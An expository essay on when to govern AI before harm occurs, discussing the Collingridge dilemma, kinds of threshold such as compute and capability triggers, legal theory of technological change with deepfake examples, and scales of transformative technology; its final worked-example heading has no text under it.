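# Thresholds of technological change as a reason to govern AI before harm occurs

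## What governing AI in advance means, and the kinds of threshold

Anticipatory governance means putting rules, institutions and preparations in place before a technology's expected harms occur. In most countries, for example, a company must show a regulator trial results before it may sell a new drug. For artificial intelligence (AI), such measures include duties to test a model before release, to guard it against theft, or to withhold it if the tests go badly. People who favour these measures argue that AI has crossed, or will soon cross, a threshold, meaning a level of some quantity at which the case for governing changes or a rule begins to apply. They mostly do not argue that the worst harms have already happened. Critics reply that nobody knows where the threshold is, that the harms are speculative, or that existing law will be adequate.

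The academic definition of anticipatory governance covers more than law. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which grew out of work on nanotechnology, defines it as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". This capacity consists of foresight, public engagement and the integration of different disciplines. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to AI. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence (for example, a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Thresholds are meant to determine when a government should use such capacities, since listing them does not.

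### Before harm and after it

An alternative to governing AI in advance is to wait for harm and make whoever causes it pay. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches and found that the choice between them depends on whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

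Ability to pay matters a good deal for AI because a developer can lose only what it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to buy a $100 million safeguard that would remove the danger. If victims could not trace the damage to the model, the incentive would be even weaker.

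Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which often favors liability over rules set in advance. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that regulation alone doesn't produce the right level of safety because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability alone doesn't because some wrongdoers escape suit or cannot pay. Using both is generally better. The case for rules in advance is therefore strongest for harms that are very large or hard to trace, and much weaker for ordinary damage when whoever caused it is easy to identify and able to pay.

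In a chapter on technology governance for the OECD, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer (2018) criticize the conventional tools, including liability, risk assessment, product standards and export controls. They argue that these tools tend to deal with immediate, countable consequences, or to come in only after engineers have made the main design decisions.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The classic explanation of why it is hard to act before those decisions comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) lays out his argument. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, in Collingridge's words,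 "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later the effects were plain, but by then societies depended on cars.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) treats the two problems here separately, as conditions of knowledge and conditions of control. The information problem exists because a technology's effects depend on what people build with it and how they adjust to it. The power problem arises as the technology becomes entrenched. Other technologies, firms and habits come to depend on it, and the people who profit from it resist change. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) draws further obstacles from Collingridge's work. Competitors race to perfect one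 design and stop looking at others, experts defend the technology they have committed to, and large installations with long lead times are expensive to undo. Better forecasting would help only with the information problem.

The dilemma is too strong if taken strictly, because it would make all control of technology hopeless. Croy points out that knowledge comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not foresee everything about the electric car, but they could foresee far more than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908. Parson adds that new technologies often do harm through known mechanisms. A new engine may be poorly understood while its exhaust is chemically familiar. Parson finds that regulators have struggled more with newly discovered mechanisms of harm than with new technologies. This only partly applies to AI. Criminals have long exploited flaws in software, so a model that finds such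 flaws could do harm through a known mechanism. But Parson also lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, whose risks depend heavily on how people use them, and these are among the hardest to manage.

Collingridge had little faith in better prediction, and in the 1980 book he recommends favoring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution. Even a policy designed to work without prediction therefore seems to require some.

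A related claim is that law lags behind technology, which writers on regulation often call the pacing problem. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, warns that governance may respond too slowly to shape AI's path before that path becomes locked in. Parson agrees that regulation often lags but finds that it also often catches up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments started cleaning them up. Parson counts this as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage occurs in the meantime.

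Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, is more suspicious of the claim, describing the demand for new rules as a knee-jerk reaction to novelty and noting that companies join in when they expect rules that suit them. Sometimes there is a real "regulatory disconnect", where existing rules no longer deal satisfactorily with what people do. But contract and tort law have absorbed major social changes since Roman times. The fact that a law is older than a technology therefore proves very little, and someone still has to show where the law fails.

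### How a threshold is meant to help

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. A government that accepts the dilemma therefore still cannot tell from it whether acting this year would be too soon.

A threshold ties a rule to a condition instead of a date. Legislators can agree now that certain safeguards must follow if a model breaks into a bank in a test, without predicting whether AI will be able to do so in 2027 or 2035. This eases the information problem, because observing a sign is easier than forecasting when it will appear. It may also ease the power problem, because people settle the response before so many interests have formed around the technology they want to restrain. The approach fits Guston's account of anticipation, in a contribution to Winickoff and Pfotenhauer's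 chapter, as asking about plausible futures rather than predicting a particular one. Guston thinks anticipatory governance offers the best hope of living within the dilemma, but does not think it resolves it.

Thresholds still require quite a lot of prediction. Somebody has to know which sign comes before the harm, somebody has to watch for it, and it has to appear early enough for people to respond. If safeguards take a year to build and serious attacks follow the sign by six months, the threshold fails even though everyone saw it crossed. Setting the threshold lower adds a margin, but choosing that margin requires estimating how fast the technology is moving. That estimate is also a forecast, though a more modest one than predicting the year the harm will occur.

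### Five things people call a threshold

People use the word "threshold" for at least five different things, and arguments about AI often shift from one meaning to another. The example of a model that finds flaws in software can show the differences.

Suppose testers give the model the code of some widely used programs, and it finds serious flaws that nobody had reported and writes working attacks on them. If a regulator or developer had already set that performance as the level that calls for safeguards, the model has crossed a capability threshold. Capability here means what the model can do when testers make a reasonable effort to bring out its best performance, regardless of who will later use it. At this stage each attack might cost thousands of dollars in computing and need an expert to direct it.

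An affordance is an action that a technology makes possible, or much easier, for particular people in a particular setting. When a model capable of hacking becomes cheaper and somebody builds it into a simple tool, people with no training can break into systems that used to be out of their reach. This new affordance can appear without any change in the model's test score. A developer can also delay an affordance by keeping the model from the public, even while its capability rises. When asking whether the law should change, Leenes looks at what people can newly do, following the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses.

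Expected losses may now rise, with more break-ins, higher insurance prices and lost days of work at hospitals. A threshold of social impact would be a level of loss, or of change in how people live and organise themselves, above which a society treats the technology as a different kind of problem. Cheap attacks do not guarantee that this threshold is crossed. Defenders can run the same model on their own code and repair what it finds, and losses might even fall. Impact is the closest sign to what people care about, but it arrives last, so a government that wants to govern in advance has to act on a forecast of impact or on one of the other signs.

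A risk threshold is the greatest combination of probability and severity that a decision-maker will accept. A government might tolerate a 1% yearly chance of an attack that cuts off one town's electricity for an hour, but not the same chance of a month-long nationwide blackout. Testers and economists can estimate the probabilities, but how much danger to accept is a value judgement, so two governments with the same evidence may reasonably set different thresholds. Safeguards can also bring the risk back below the threshold without changing the model's capabilities.

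Finally, a model crosses a compute threshold when its developer uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train it. Some legislators have written such thresholds into statutes. Compute is an easily measured proxy for abilities that are hard to measure, such as finding software flaws. A developer can count the operations, and can estimate them before training starts. But a huge weather-forecasting model could cross the threshold without being able to find software flaws. Better methods could also let a later developer stay well below the threshold and still build a model that finds flaws as well as one above it.

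The statement "AI has crossed a threshold" is too vague to check. Anyone who argues from the amount of compute to the need for action has to show several more things, each with its own evidence: that the compute produced the capability, that people who would misuse the capability can get access to it, that they will do more damage than defenders prevent, and that the resulting risk is more than the public should bear.

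### A reason to govern and a trigger inside a rule

Thresholds also differ in purpose. Some serve as a reason to govern AI at all, as when a member of parliament says the country needs a law on AI developers because models can now find serious software flaws. Such a threshold can be somewhat vague and can rest on many sorts of evidence, because it is meant to persuade people to start making rules.

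A rule may contain a trigger, an observable condition that requires a particular action. For example, if a model completes half the tasks in a named test, its developer must delay release until outside experts have checked the safeguards. Some AI companies use capability thresholds in a similar way in their own safety policies. A trigger has to be precise enough that someone can measure it and everyone knows what action it requires. "Dangerous in the hands of criminals" is a good reason for a law but too vague to be a trigger. An amount of compute can be a trigger because an official can use it to decide which companies must file a report, though the number of operations would be an odd reason to want a law.

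Whether AI needs governing is a separate question from whether a particular trigger is a good one. Someone may think AI badly needs governing and still consider compute a poor trigger. A sceptic who thinks the danger is remote might support a trigger anyway, because most of its costs arise only if the condition is met, although testing costs money from the start.

Parson's worry about weakly defined technologies applies most strongly to triggers. When one name covers many different activities, rules based on that name can easily restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. A fixed legal boundary is also easy to get around. Parson cites the clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which later scientific advances readily avoided.

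### Acting too early and acting too late

Winickoff (2023), in slides on the Collingridge dilemma, describes the risks of governing a technology too early or too late. Governments that act early may not see its full consequences, and may write misguided rules or constrain innovation needlessly. If they wait, the technology will already be widely embedded, and remedies applied after the fact may come too late.

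With the flaw-finding model, acting too early might mean requiring a licence so hard to get that small security firms stop using such models, while criminals abroad carry on. The rule would then make things worse, because the flaws would stay in the software. Acting too late might mean waiting for proof of large losses, by which time copies of the model are circulating and nobody can recall them. Lowering the threshold makes the late error less likely and the early error more likely, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both requires a sign that tracks the coming harm more closely.

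Parson gives a reason to expect governments to regulate too late. The benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective, so supporters organise sooner than opponents. Leenes's account of the regulatory reflex suggests that governments regulate too hastily. These can both be right, since loud calls for rules can begin years before any binding rule arrives.

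Either error does more harm if people cannot undo it. Parson argues that officials must be able to tighten, loosen or change the scope of controls adopted under deep uncertainty, and that expert bodies should have more authority to do this, but concedes that this shift in authority raises problems of accountability and democratic legitimacy. Croy's point about the drawbacks of flexibility also applies to rules, because a company finds it harder to plan around a rule that may change every year.

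A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. Genus and Stirling recall that the findings of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, determined an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Collingridge used the case to show what can happen when a few experts dominate a field. An AI test that fails to reveal what a model can do would create the same kind of false assurance, because officials would read a score below the threshold as a sign of safety.

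## Legal theory: when new possibilities for action call for new rules

A new possibility for action does not by itself call for a new law. The telephone made new kinds of fraud possible, but existing fraud law still applied to them. Legal scholars have tried to work out when new possibilities cause problems that existing rules cannot handle, and much of this work builds on that of the Australian scholar Lyria Bennett Moses.

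Bennett Moses (2007) observes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that law restricts what people may do within the limits of what technology lets them do. When an invention extends those limits, people start doing things that legislators never considered. Most inventions don't cause this problem. An electric can opener, for example, saves time but doesn't require amending any statute.

In a 2016 chapter that Leenes quotes, Bennett Moses argues that lawyers should ask how existing law ought to adjust to sociotechnical change, rather than how to regulate a technology. Sociotechnical change is the change in what people can do, and in their practices and relations, that a technology and its social setting bring about together. For example, drones let a neighbour film an upstairs bedroom. A lawyer who starts from that new ability can check whether privacy law already forbids the filming, without first having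 to define a drone, which regulating drones would require.

### Four kinds of legal problem

Bennett Moses sorts the problems into four types. One is a gap, where people can do something new that arguably needs its own rule. For example, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors create an embryo outside the body, raised worries about health and the family, and some people wanted special laws or a ban.

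Sometimes it is unclear how an existing rule applies. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeal court ordered joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and decided the case by weighing the interests of the two adults.

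A rule can also have the wrong scope, because it covers harmless new conduct or misses harmful new conduct. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives examples of both from assisted reproduction. At least one court held that a woman who used sperm from a man other than her husband had committed adultery, while most jurisdictions had no criminal penalty for stealing an embryo.

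Finally, a rule can become obsolete because the facts that justified it have changed. An 1872 California law conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her children. The rule made sense when nobody could test paternity. Courts were hearing evidence from blood tests by the 1930s, but California did not change the rule to allow for them until 1980.

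Rules can be vague or badly targeted without any new technology, and legislators often accept these faults on purpose to keep a rule simple or reach a compromise. But when a fault arises from something legislators did not foresee, they cannot have chosen it, and more careful drafting would not have prevented it. This is a difficulty for anticipatory governance, because unforeseen developments can create the same kind of fault in a rule written early for AI.

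### From an affordance to a change in the law

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu, Maas and colleagues, 2020) describes how a technology unsettles the law. The technology creates or reveals an affordance, meaning a possibility for action. People act on it, and the legal system treats what they do as a problem. The law then develops, is displaced by something else, or breaks down. One of the paper's main examples is the deepfake, a realistic forgery made with AI, typically a video of a real person.

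An affordance can be missing for different reasons. It is uninvented if no technology makes the action possible. It is unperceived if the technology exists but nobody has noticed that it allows the action. It is unexploited if people know they could take the action but moral or social norms deter them.

Deepfakes fit all three descriptions. Convincing forged video was largely out of reach for ordinary people until about 2017, when a technique spread in which one neural network makes fakes and another tries to spot them. People later noticed a less obvious affordance. Once the public knows that video can be forged, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, without using any software. Some people who could forge a sexual video of a colleague hold back out of decency, but they may become less restrained if they see many others doing it.

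People soon used the new possibilities to make forged pornography, and in 2018 a Belgian political party circulated a fake video of Donald Trump. Legislators judged this a legal problem fairly quickly. Virginia banned the use of deepfakes in non-consensual pornography in summer 2019, and California and China adopted bans that autumn.

These bans are examples of legal development, in which lawmakers or courts add or adapt rules. The first bans came two years after the first deepfakes, which is some evidence against the idea that law always arrives far too late. But Liu and colleagues note that critics found the laws narrow and full of loopholes, and they call the approach "whack-a-mole". Legislators had concentrated on deepfake pornography and deepfakes of politicians, but fake text, or crude editing that needs no AI, might be more useful to propagandists. Technical fixes became outdated even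 faster. Early detectors looked for faces that did not blink or had badly drawn teeth, and within months new techniques had corrected both faults.

A different outcome is displacement, which Rayón-Viña (2026), reviewing Matthijs Maas's later book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), describes as AI automating or replacing established legal practices. With deepfakes, this might mean that phones digitally sign every genuine recording and platforms block anything unsigned. Forgery would then become less common without any trials, but engineers would decide what people may publish, and people would have fewer procedures for challenging those decisions.

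A body of law can also break down when nobody manages to adapt it. Early treaties on naval warfare forbade attacking civilian ships without warning and required the attacker to rescue survivors. The drafters had in mind surface ships, which had room for survivors. Submarines did not, and once navies used them in war, the rules were no longer followed. The equivalent for deepfakes would be that courts could no longer rely on any recording as evidence. Forgeries alone have not caused this, since a court can also hear witnesses and check where a recording came from.

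Liu and colleagues reserve the term "legal disruption" for changes that displace core legal presumptions or systematically upset the legal system. By that standard, forged pornography mostly calls for ordinary lawmaking, however badly it hurts the victims. A general loss of trust in recordings would be a better candidate for legal disruption.

### Acting before people use the affordance

A government that acts in advance may do so before anyone has used the affordance or any court has found the law inadequate, so it has to forecast both the conduct and the law's failure to address it.

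Such forecasts can easily focus on the wrong features of a technology. Liu and colleagues recount the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's example of the internet. In 1991 a lawyer might well have thought its essential features were cheap communication across borders and anonymity. By 1999 it was clear that states could control much of the traffic, and lawyers worried more about filtering and surveillance. By 2008 the striking feature was how cheaply people could organise joint projects. A 1991 statute that took anonymity for granted would have become badly outdated.

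The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 dated badly. Congress wanted copyright owners to be compensated for digital copying, but wrote the law for digital tapes, the technology of the time. When people began copying music over the internet, the Act provided no compensation for most of that copying. Bennett Moses therefore sees a risk in legislating early, because legislatures are slow to correct a law while the technology is still changing.

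However, legislators can wait for the first cases and still act before most of the harm occurs. *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006), a post on a blog about law and technology theory, points out that the first lawsuit over harm to an embryo arose from events in 1973, about five years before the birth of the first IVF baby. Early railway cases likewise reached the courts well before rail became a normal way to travel. A few early users can therefore expose a legal problem while the technology is still rare, which lets legislators respond to real conduct. Waiting works much less well if the first serious case could be a disaster.

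Some kinds of affordance are also easier to foresee than others. Uninvented affordances are often things people already want. For example, forgers wanted convincing fake video long before they could make it. Unexploited affordances are known by definition, so officials can watch for signs that restraint is weakening. Nobody can list unperceived affordances in advance. Early rules are therefore more likely to work for uses of AI that people already want than for unforeseen ones, which a government probably needs general powers to address.

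### Which changes give a reason to regulate

Maas's 2021 chapter, *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change*, tries to identify when an AI application creates a real reason for new regulation. It criticises policymakers who take AI applications one at a time and lawyers who look only at the effects on their own field of law. Maas proposes also examining how, when and why AI enables changes in what people do across many fields.

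The 2025 book divides AI into four layers: computational techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications that firms and individuals build from those capabilities, and the resulting changes in behaviour, social relations and power. Maas wants regulation to target the last layer. A better algorithm for generating faces calls for a rule if it helps change what people can do to each other, not simply because it is better.

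Even then, a change in affordance calls for regulation only if it creates a recognised ground for regulating. One ground is market failure. If buyers cannot tell a carefully tested model from a careless one, developers have little reason to pay for the tests. Another is a threat to people's rights or safety, as when someone forges a sexual video of another person. A third is harm to social or democratic institutions. If voters stop believing any recording, the public as a whole is harmed, though perhaps no individual has an injury to sue over. The last is incoherence in the law, for instance if one statute held a person to a contract signed by their AI agent and another treated the same signature as void.

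These grounds need different kinds of evidence, some of which are easier to get before harm occurs. Lawyers can find incoherence before anyone is harmed, by reading the statutes and applying them to hypothetical situations. Economists can make at least part of the case for a market failure from what buyers and sellers know. Showing a threat to safety requires evidence about what the technology does and who would misuse it. Harm to institutions is the hardest to show in advance, because it depends on how millions of people will react.

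A ground for regulation is also not enough by itself to justify a new rule. A determined advocate could find one of the four grounds for almost any technology, including television, but would still have to show that existing law fails and that the proposed rule would do more good than harm.

To help choose a response, Maas distinguishes six "problem logics": ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes, shared benefits that people might fail to obtain, and disruption of governance itself. A deepfake used to rob a bank customer is a security threat, and better identity checks may solve it. Those checks would not address a general loss of trust in recordings, which is a structural change.

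Rayón-Viña finds the scheme useful but objects that it requires analytical skill and co-ordination that many public administrations lack. Maas says little about who would build this capacity or pay for it. Rayón-Viña also finds that Maas treats questions of power too lightly, including who gains and who loses from each reform. This is a serious problem for rules made in advance, because developers know much more than officials.

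### When a change of degree becomes a change of kind

Much of what AI lets people do is not strictly new. People forged photographs, wrote propaganda and broke into computers long before AI could help them. A sceptic can fairly say that AI only makes these things easier, which does not turn them into different crimes.

Bennett Moses agrees up to a point. If a factory can make a widget slightly faster or more cheaply, the law rarely needs to respond. But *Recurring Dilemmas* also gives a good counterexample, in which a fall in cost defeated the purpose of a law. At common law, cattle owners had to pay for damage their animals did on other people's land. To protect grazing on the open range, some American states passed laws that let farmers recover damages only if they had put up a proper fence. Fencing a large area was expensive, so the range stayed open. Then barbed wire made fences cheap,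 farmers enclosed the land, and the laws no longer protected open grazing.

Only the price of a fence was new. The law never mentioned that price, but its effect depended on it. This suggests asking whether legislators would have written the rule differently if they had known the new price or how many people would have access. If so, a change of degree has become a change of kind for that rule. The same fall in price might make no difference to other rules.

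Enforcement often depends on how much an offence costs to commit. Suppose the police in some state can investigate 200 complaints of forged video a year. When a convincing forgery costs $20,000, they receive 50 complaints and can investigate them all. When the price falls to $1, they receive 20,000 and can investigate only 1%. Each forgery is the same offence as before, but the law no longer deters many people. Legislators might now want to require platforms to remove forgeries or toolmakers to prevent them, although neither duty would have been worthwhile at 50 complaints.

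Wider access can have a similar effect even if the price stays the same. When only trained professionals can do something dangerous, a government can rely on licences and the threat of ending a career. Those controls do little against amateurs, who have no licence to lose.

New safeguards can also change the law. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that a railway worker took on the ordinary risks of the job, partly because it thought workers were well placed to keep each other safe. But only the companies could install power brakes and automatic couplers, which were invented later. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required safety equipment and stopped companies without it from arguing that injured workers had accepted the risk. Better safeguards for AI could similarly strengthen the case for requiring them, even if AI became no more dangerous.

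This test doesn't produce an exact threshold, because actions usually become easier gradually and people will disagree about when a rule stops working. But it does require anyone who says AI makes an action easier to name the rule that depended on that action being difficult.

### Is novelty a reason for new rules?

Leenes's example of a knee-jerk call for new rules is artists who want new laws against AI companies that use their work. In 2023 the US Supreme Court applied ordinary copyright doctrine to rule for a photographer in a dispute over Andy Warhol's image of the musician Prince. Leenes takes this as a hint that existing law might also handle the AI cases. The hint is fairly weak, because Warhol did not use AI and the case did not involve copying millions of works to train a model.

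The general point is much stronger than the example, and Bennett Moses largely agrees with it. Her earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, notes that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a high-tech device. A Massachusetts court had little difficulty treating a name typed at the end of an email as a signature, since earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

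Defenders of early rules can accept all of this, because their argument depends on a particular new affordance and a particular failure of existing law, rather than on novelty in general. Leenes applies this approach to self-driving cars, where the colour and the number of wheels are irrelevant, but the absence of a traditional driver may matter because many traffic rules are addressed to one. Governments did write special rules for automated vehicles, and almost every US state had a ride-hailing statute by 2018. That doesn't prove the new rules were necessary, particularly since the companies had lobbied for them. Still, whether a technology is new does not by itself settle whether it needs new rules.

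### Can general law cope?

A related objection is that general law will usually be enough. The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued this about the internet in 1996. He compared "cyberlaw" to a "law of the horse", which would collect every case about horse sales, people kicked by horses and veterinary care for horses. He thought students would learn more by studying the general law of contract and injury and then applying it to horses.

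*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies a stronger version of the argument to technologies such as ChatGPT and deepfakes. New technologies since the printing press have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson argues that the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace durable principles with brittle special rules. Dickinson prefers existing general rules, such as compensation for harm and freedom of contract, which apply to everyone whether or not they are politically popular.

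There are good reasons to rely on the courts, as Dickinson would. When companies moved their records onto computers, the rule that required an original entry for business records to be used as evidence stopped making sense, and many courts simply adapted it. A victim of a deepfake may already be able to sue for defamation, and a forger who uses one to steal money has committed fraud. Liu and colleagues also dislike narrow special-purpose laws, but they conclude that governments need a broader framework for AI.

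Still, courts do not always cope well. In one nineteenth-century case the Illinois Supreme Court decided that railway lines were a kind of public thoroughfare, so the railway had no duty to fence them to protect its neighbours' animals. In a later case the lines were held not to be a public thoroughfare, and the railway won again. General principles can leave plenty of room for inconsistent rulings, and a large company that is often in court may be better placed to benefit from them.

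Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, reply directly to Easterbrook that AI needs its own rules because it is opaque, acts with some autonomy and creates risks across whole systems. Some of their examples, such as a fast-food ordering system that misunderstands customers or a magazine accused of publishing AI-written articles, give this argument little support because they sound like matters for management or consumer law. A better example is a chatbot built for customer service that people start using for mental health advice. Its risks change a great deal without anyone selling a new product, so a regulator who checked it only for its original purpose would miss the new risks.

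The more convincing reply is that compensation is sometimes an inadequate remedy. As Shavell's comparison showed, it works badly when victims cannot trace whoever caused the harm or recover enough money from them, as with an anonymous forger abroad. Money also cannot undo some harms. If a fake video changes the result of an election, damages awarded a year later do not reverse that result. Easterbrook's and Dickinson's arguments are therefore strong for most everyday uses of AI, and legislators can confine special rules to the harms that general law cannot repair.

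### Should rules be technology-neutral?

Many lawyers and governments prefer technology-neutral rules, which describe a result or a kind of conduct without naming a technology. They expect such rules to treat competing products fairly and to last longer. For example, a ban on publishing fabricated sexual images of a person without consent would cover deepfakes, but also hand-edited photographs and images made with future technologies, which a ban on "deepfakes" might miss.

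Bennett Moses uses car brakes to illustrate the limits of technology-neutral law. A law requiring every car to have anti-lock brakes would be unfair to makers of a rival system that works equally well. Legislators could instead require every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road, which is neutral between all existing brakes. But if someone invented a car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, it would be illegal despite being safe. The drafters could keep making the wording more general until the law said only that everyone must act so as to preserve human life. That rule would be perfectly neutral, but manufacturers would not know how to comply with it.

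Drafters can therefore write rules that are neutral between known technologies, but they cannot reliably do the same for unknown ones. Bennett Moses concludes that neutrality should be a goal for the legal system as a whole. Agencies, courts and law reform bodies would keep adjusting rules as technology changes, and an individual statute could name a technology that differed from others in a relevant way. For instance, it might be reasonable to restrict unsolicited faxes more than unsolicited emails, because their costs differ.

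The European Union's AI Act ran into these limits while it was still a draft. The European Commission intended its 2021 proposal to be technology-neutral, and the proposal regulated AI mainly by use. General-purpose models fitted this approach badly because they have no single use, and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators added provisions specifically for them.

Technology-neutral wording is especially difficult for rules that apply before harm. A ban on publishing forged sexual images can ignore how the forger made them, because it applies to something a person has done. When drafting a duty to test AI models before release, legislators have to specify which models it covers before there are any victims or user conduct to refer to. They have to use facts about the model, such as the computing power used to train it or its score on a test, and these are the details most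 likely to go out of date. Such a duty will usually need some technology-specific wording, and someone should have the power to change it.

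## Scales for judging how large a technological change is

The legal argument for early rules depends on a particular rule failing. Another common argument is that AI will change society as much as electricity or the Industrial Revolution did, so governments should prepare before that happens. Checking that claim requires a way to measure the size of a change. Philosophers and futures researchers have proposed levels and lists of criteria, while economists mostly look at growth in output. These scales often give different results, and a technology can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

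### Three levels of transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects on society rather than its resemblance to human intelligence. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out that people use the term for very different degrees of change. Consultants write that AI is transforming finance, while the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

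Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of technological change. All three require the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this condition because hospitals and trade now depend on it, and removing it would probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons also meet it, because they permanently changed what great powers risk by going to war.

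The three levels of AI-driven change differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI would also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought irreversible. Such a change would be comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which no single technology clearly caused.

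Irreversibility alone is a poor measure of how important a change is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is now very unlikely to change, but hardly anyone thinks it needs regulation. The test also leaves out some serious harms, such as racial and gender bias in AI systems, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude because society can largely reverse it. A low rank on this scale is therefore not evidence that a technology is harmless.

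A bigger difficulty is that people can only apply the irreversibility test properly once a change has happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore define the levels by a technology's potential, so that people can use them in advance. But this also makes a badly wrong forecast hard to identify, because the technology may have had potential that it never fulfilled. They accept that claims about potential are likely to be highly subjective.

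They also doubt that the levels will arrive in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to any broader transformation, and a sudden advance in AI could have radical effects without milder ones first. If so, a government that waits for AI to transform one industry before preparing for anything larger may get no warning.

The levels are useful for deciding who should prepare. Preparing for a narrow transformation of warfare is mainly a job for defence ministries and diplomats, while preparing for a broad transformation would involve most of a government. But a technology's level doesn't show that anyone should restrict it. Electricity, for example, is on the middle level, and very few people wish governments had stopped it.

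### First-order and second-order disruption

Many writers prefer the term "disruption", which the business scholar Clayton Christensen made popular for new products that overturn a market. *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (Hopster, 2021) summarises a broader scheme, published by Schuelke-Leech in 2018, in which a first-order disruption changes one market or industry. A second-order disruption also affects social relationships, institutions, public policy and the physical environment. Technologies that cause second-order disruption usually combine several inventions and spread through many industries.

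For example, a program that writes advertising copy might bankrupt many agencies, which would be a first-order disruption. It would be a second-order disruption if people stopped assuming that a person had written the messages they receive. Schuelke-Leech does not expect a single second-order technology to drive growth across the whole economy, though several together might. A second-order disruption could therefore fail to show up in growth statistics.

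Hopster and Maas (2023) use the same two terms for a different distinction in *The technology triad*. They call a problem first-order if existing laws and ethical norms can handle it, and a disruption second-order if it puts those norms themselves in doubt. How the laws of war apply to an autonomous weapon is a first-order question. But if nobody would be responsible for what such a weapon does, as some scholars argue, the laws of war may no longer make sense as written, which would be a second-order disruption.

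The two versions can classify the same change differently. The loss of a million jobs across many industries would be second-order in Schuelke-Leech's version, but first-order in Hopster and Maas's if ordinary unemployment insurance could deal with it. Hopster and Maas's version is closer to Bennett Moses's question of whether existing law still works, and it gives a better reason to review the law. It does not give a reason to ban anything, because the right response to an outdated norm may be to relax it.

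### Hopster's seven criteria

Hopster thinks Schuelke-Leech's scheme overlooks how technologies change values, knowledge and basic concepts. Hopster also treats social disruptiveness, a technology's potential to disrupt society, as a matter of degree and proposes seven criteria for judging it.

Depth is how far a technology unsettles basic beliefs, norms and human capacities. The mechanical ventilator challenged the distinction between life and death, while the floppy disk changed an industry and very little else. Range is the number of domains affected. Powered exoskeletons might matter a good deal to armies but to few other people. Valence is how strongly people feel about the effects, whether they welcome or fear them, so an artificial womb would score far higher than a better battery.

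Ethical salience is how serious the moral questions are. Plastic coffee capsules raised questions about waste, but genome editing raises much harder ones about human enhancement. Uncertainty covers difficulty in predicting effects and confusion about what is right. The last two criteria are pace and reversibility. Changes are more disruptive when they are faster or harder to undo.

A technology can be important without being disruptive. Modern cities could not function without wastewater treatment, but Hopster calls it a socially sustaining technology because it keeps existing practices going. Disruption can also be good. A cheap drug that stopped ageing would presumably score very high on all seven criteria, and many people would want it.

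A technology does not have to meet every criterion, and Hopster does not assign weights to the criteria. Depth is "undoubtedly a core criterion" and reversibility is arguably a subsidiary one, but Hopster leaves open how important the others are, and there may be further criteria.

### A worked example: AI companions and automated AI research

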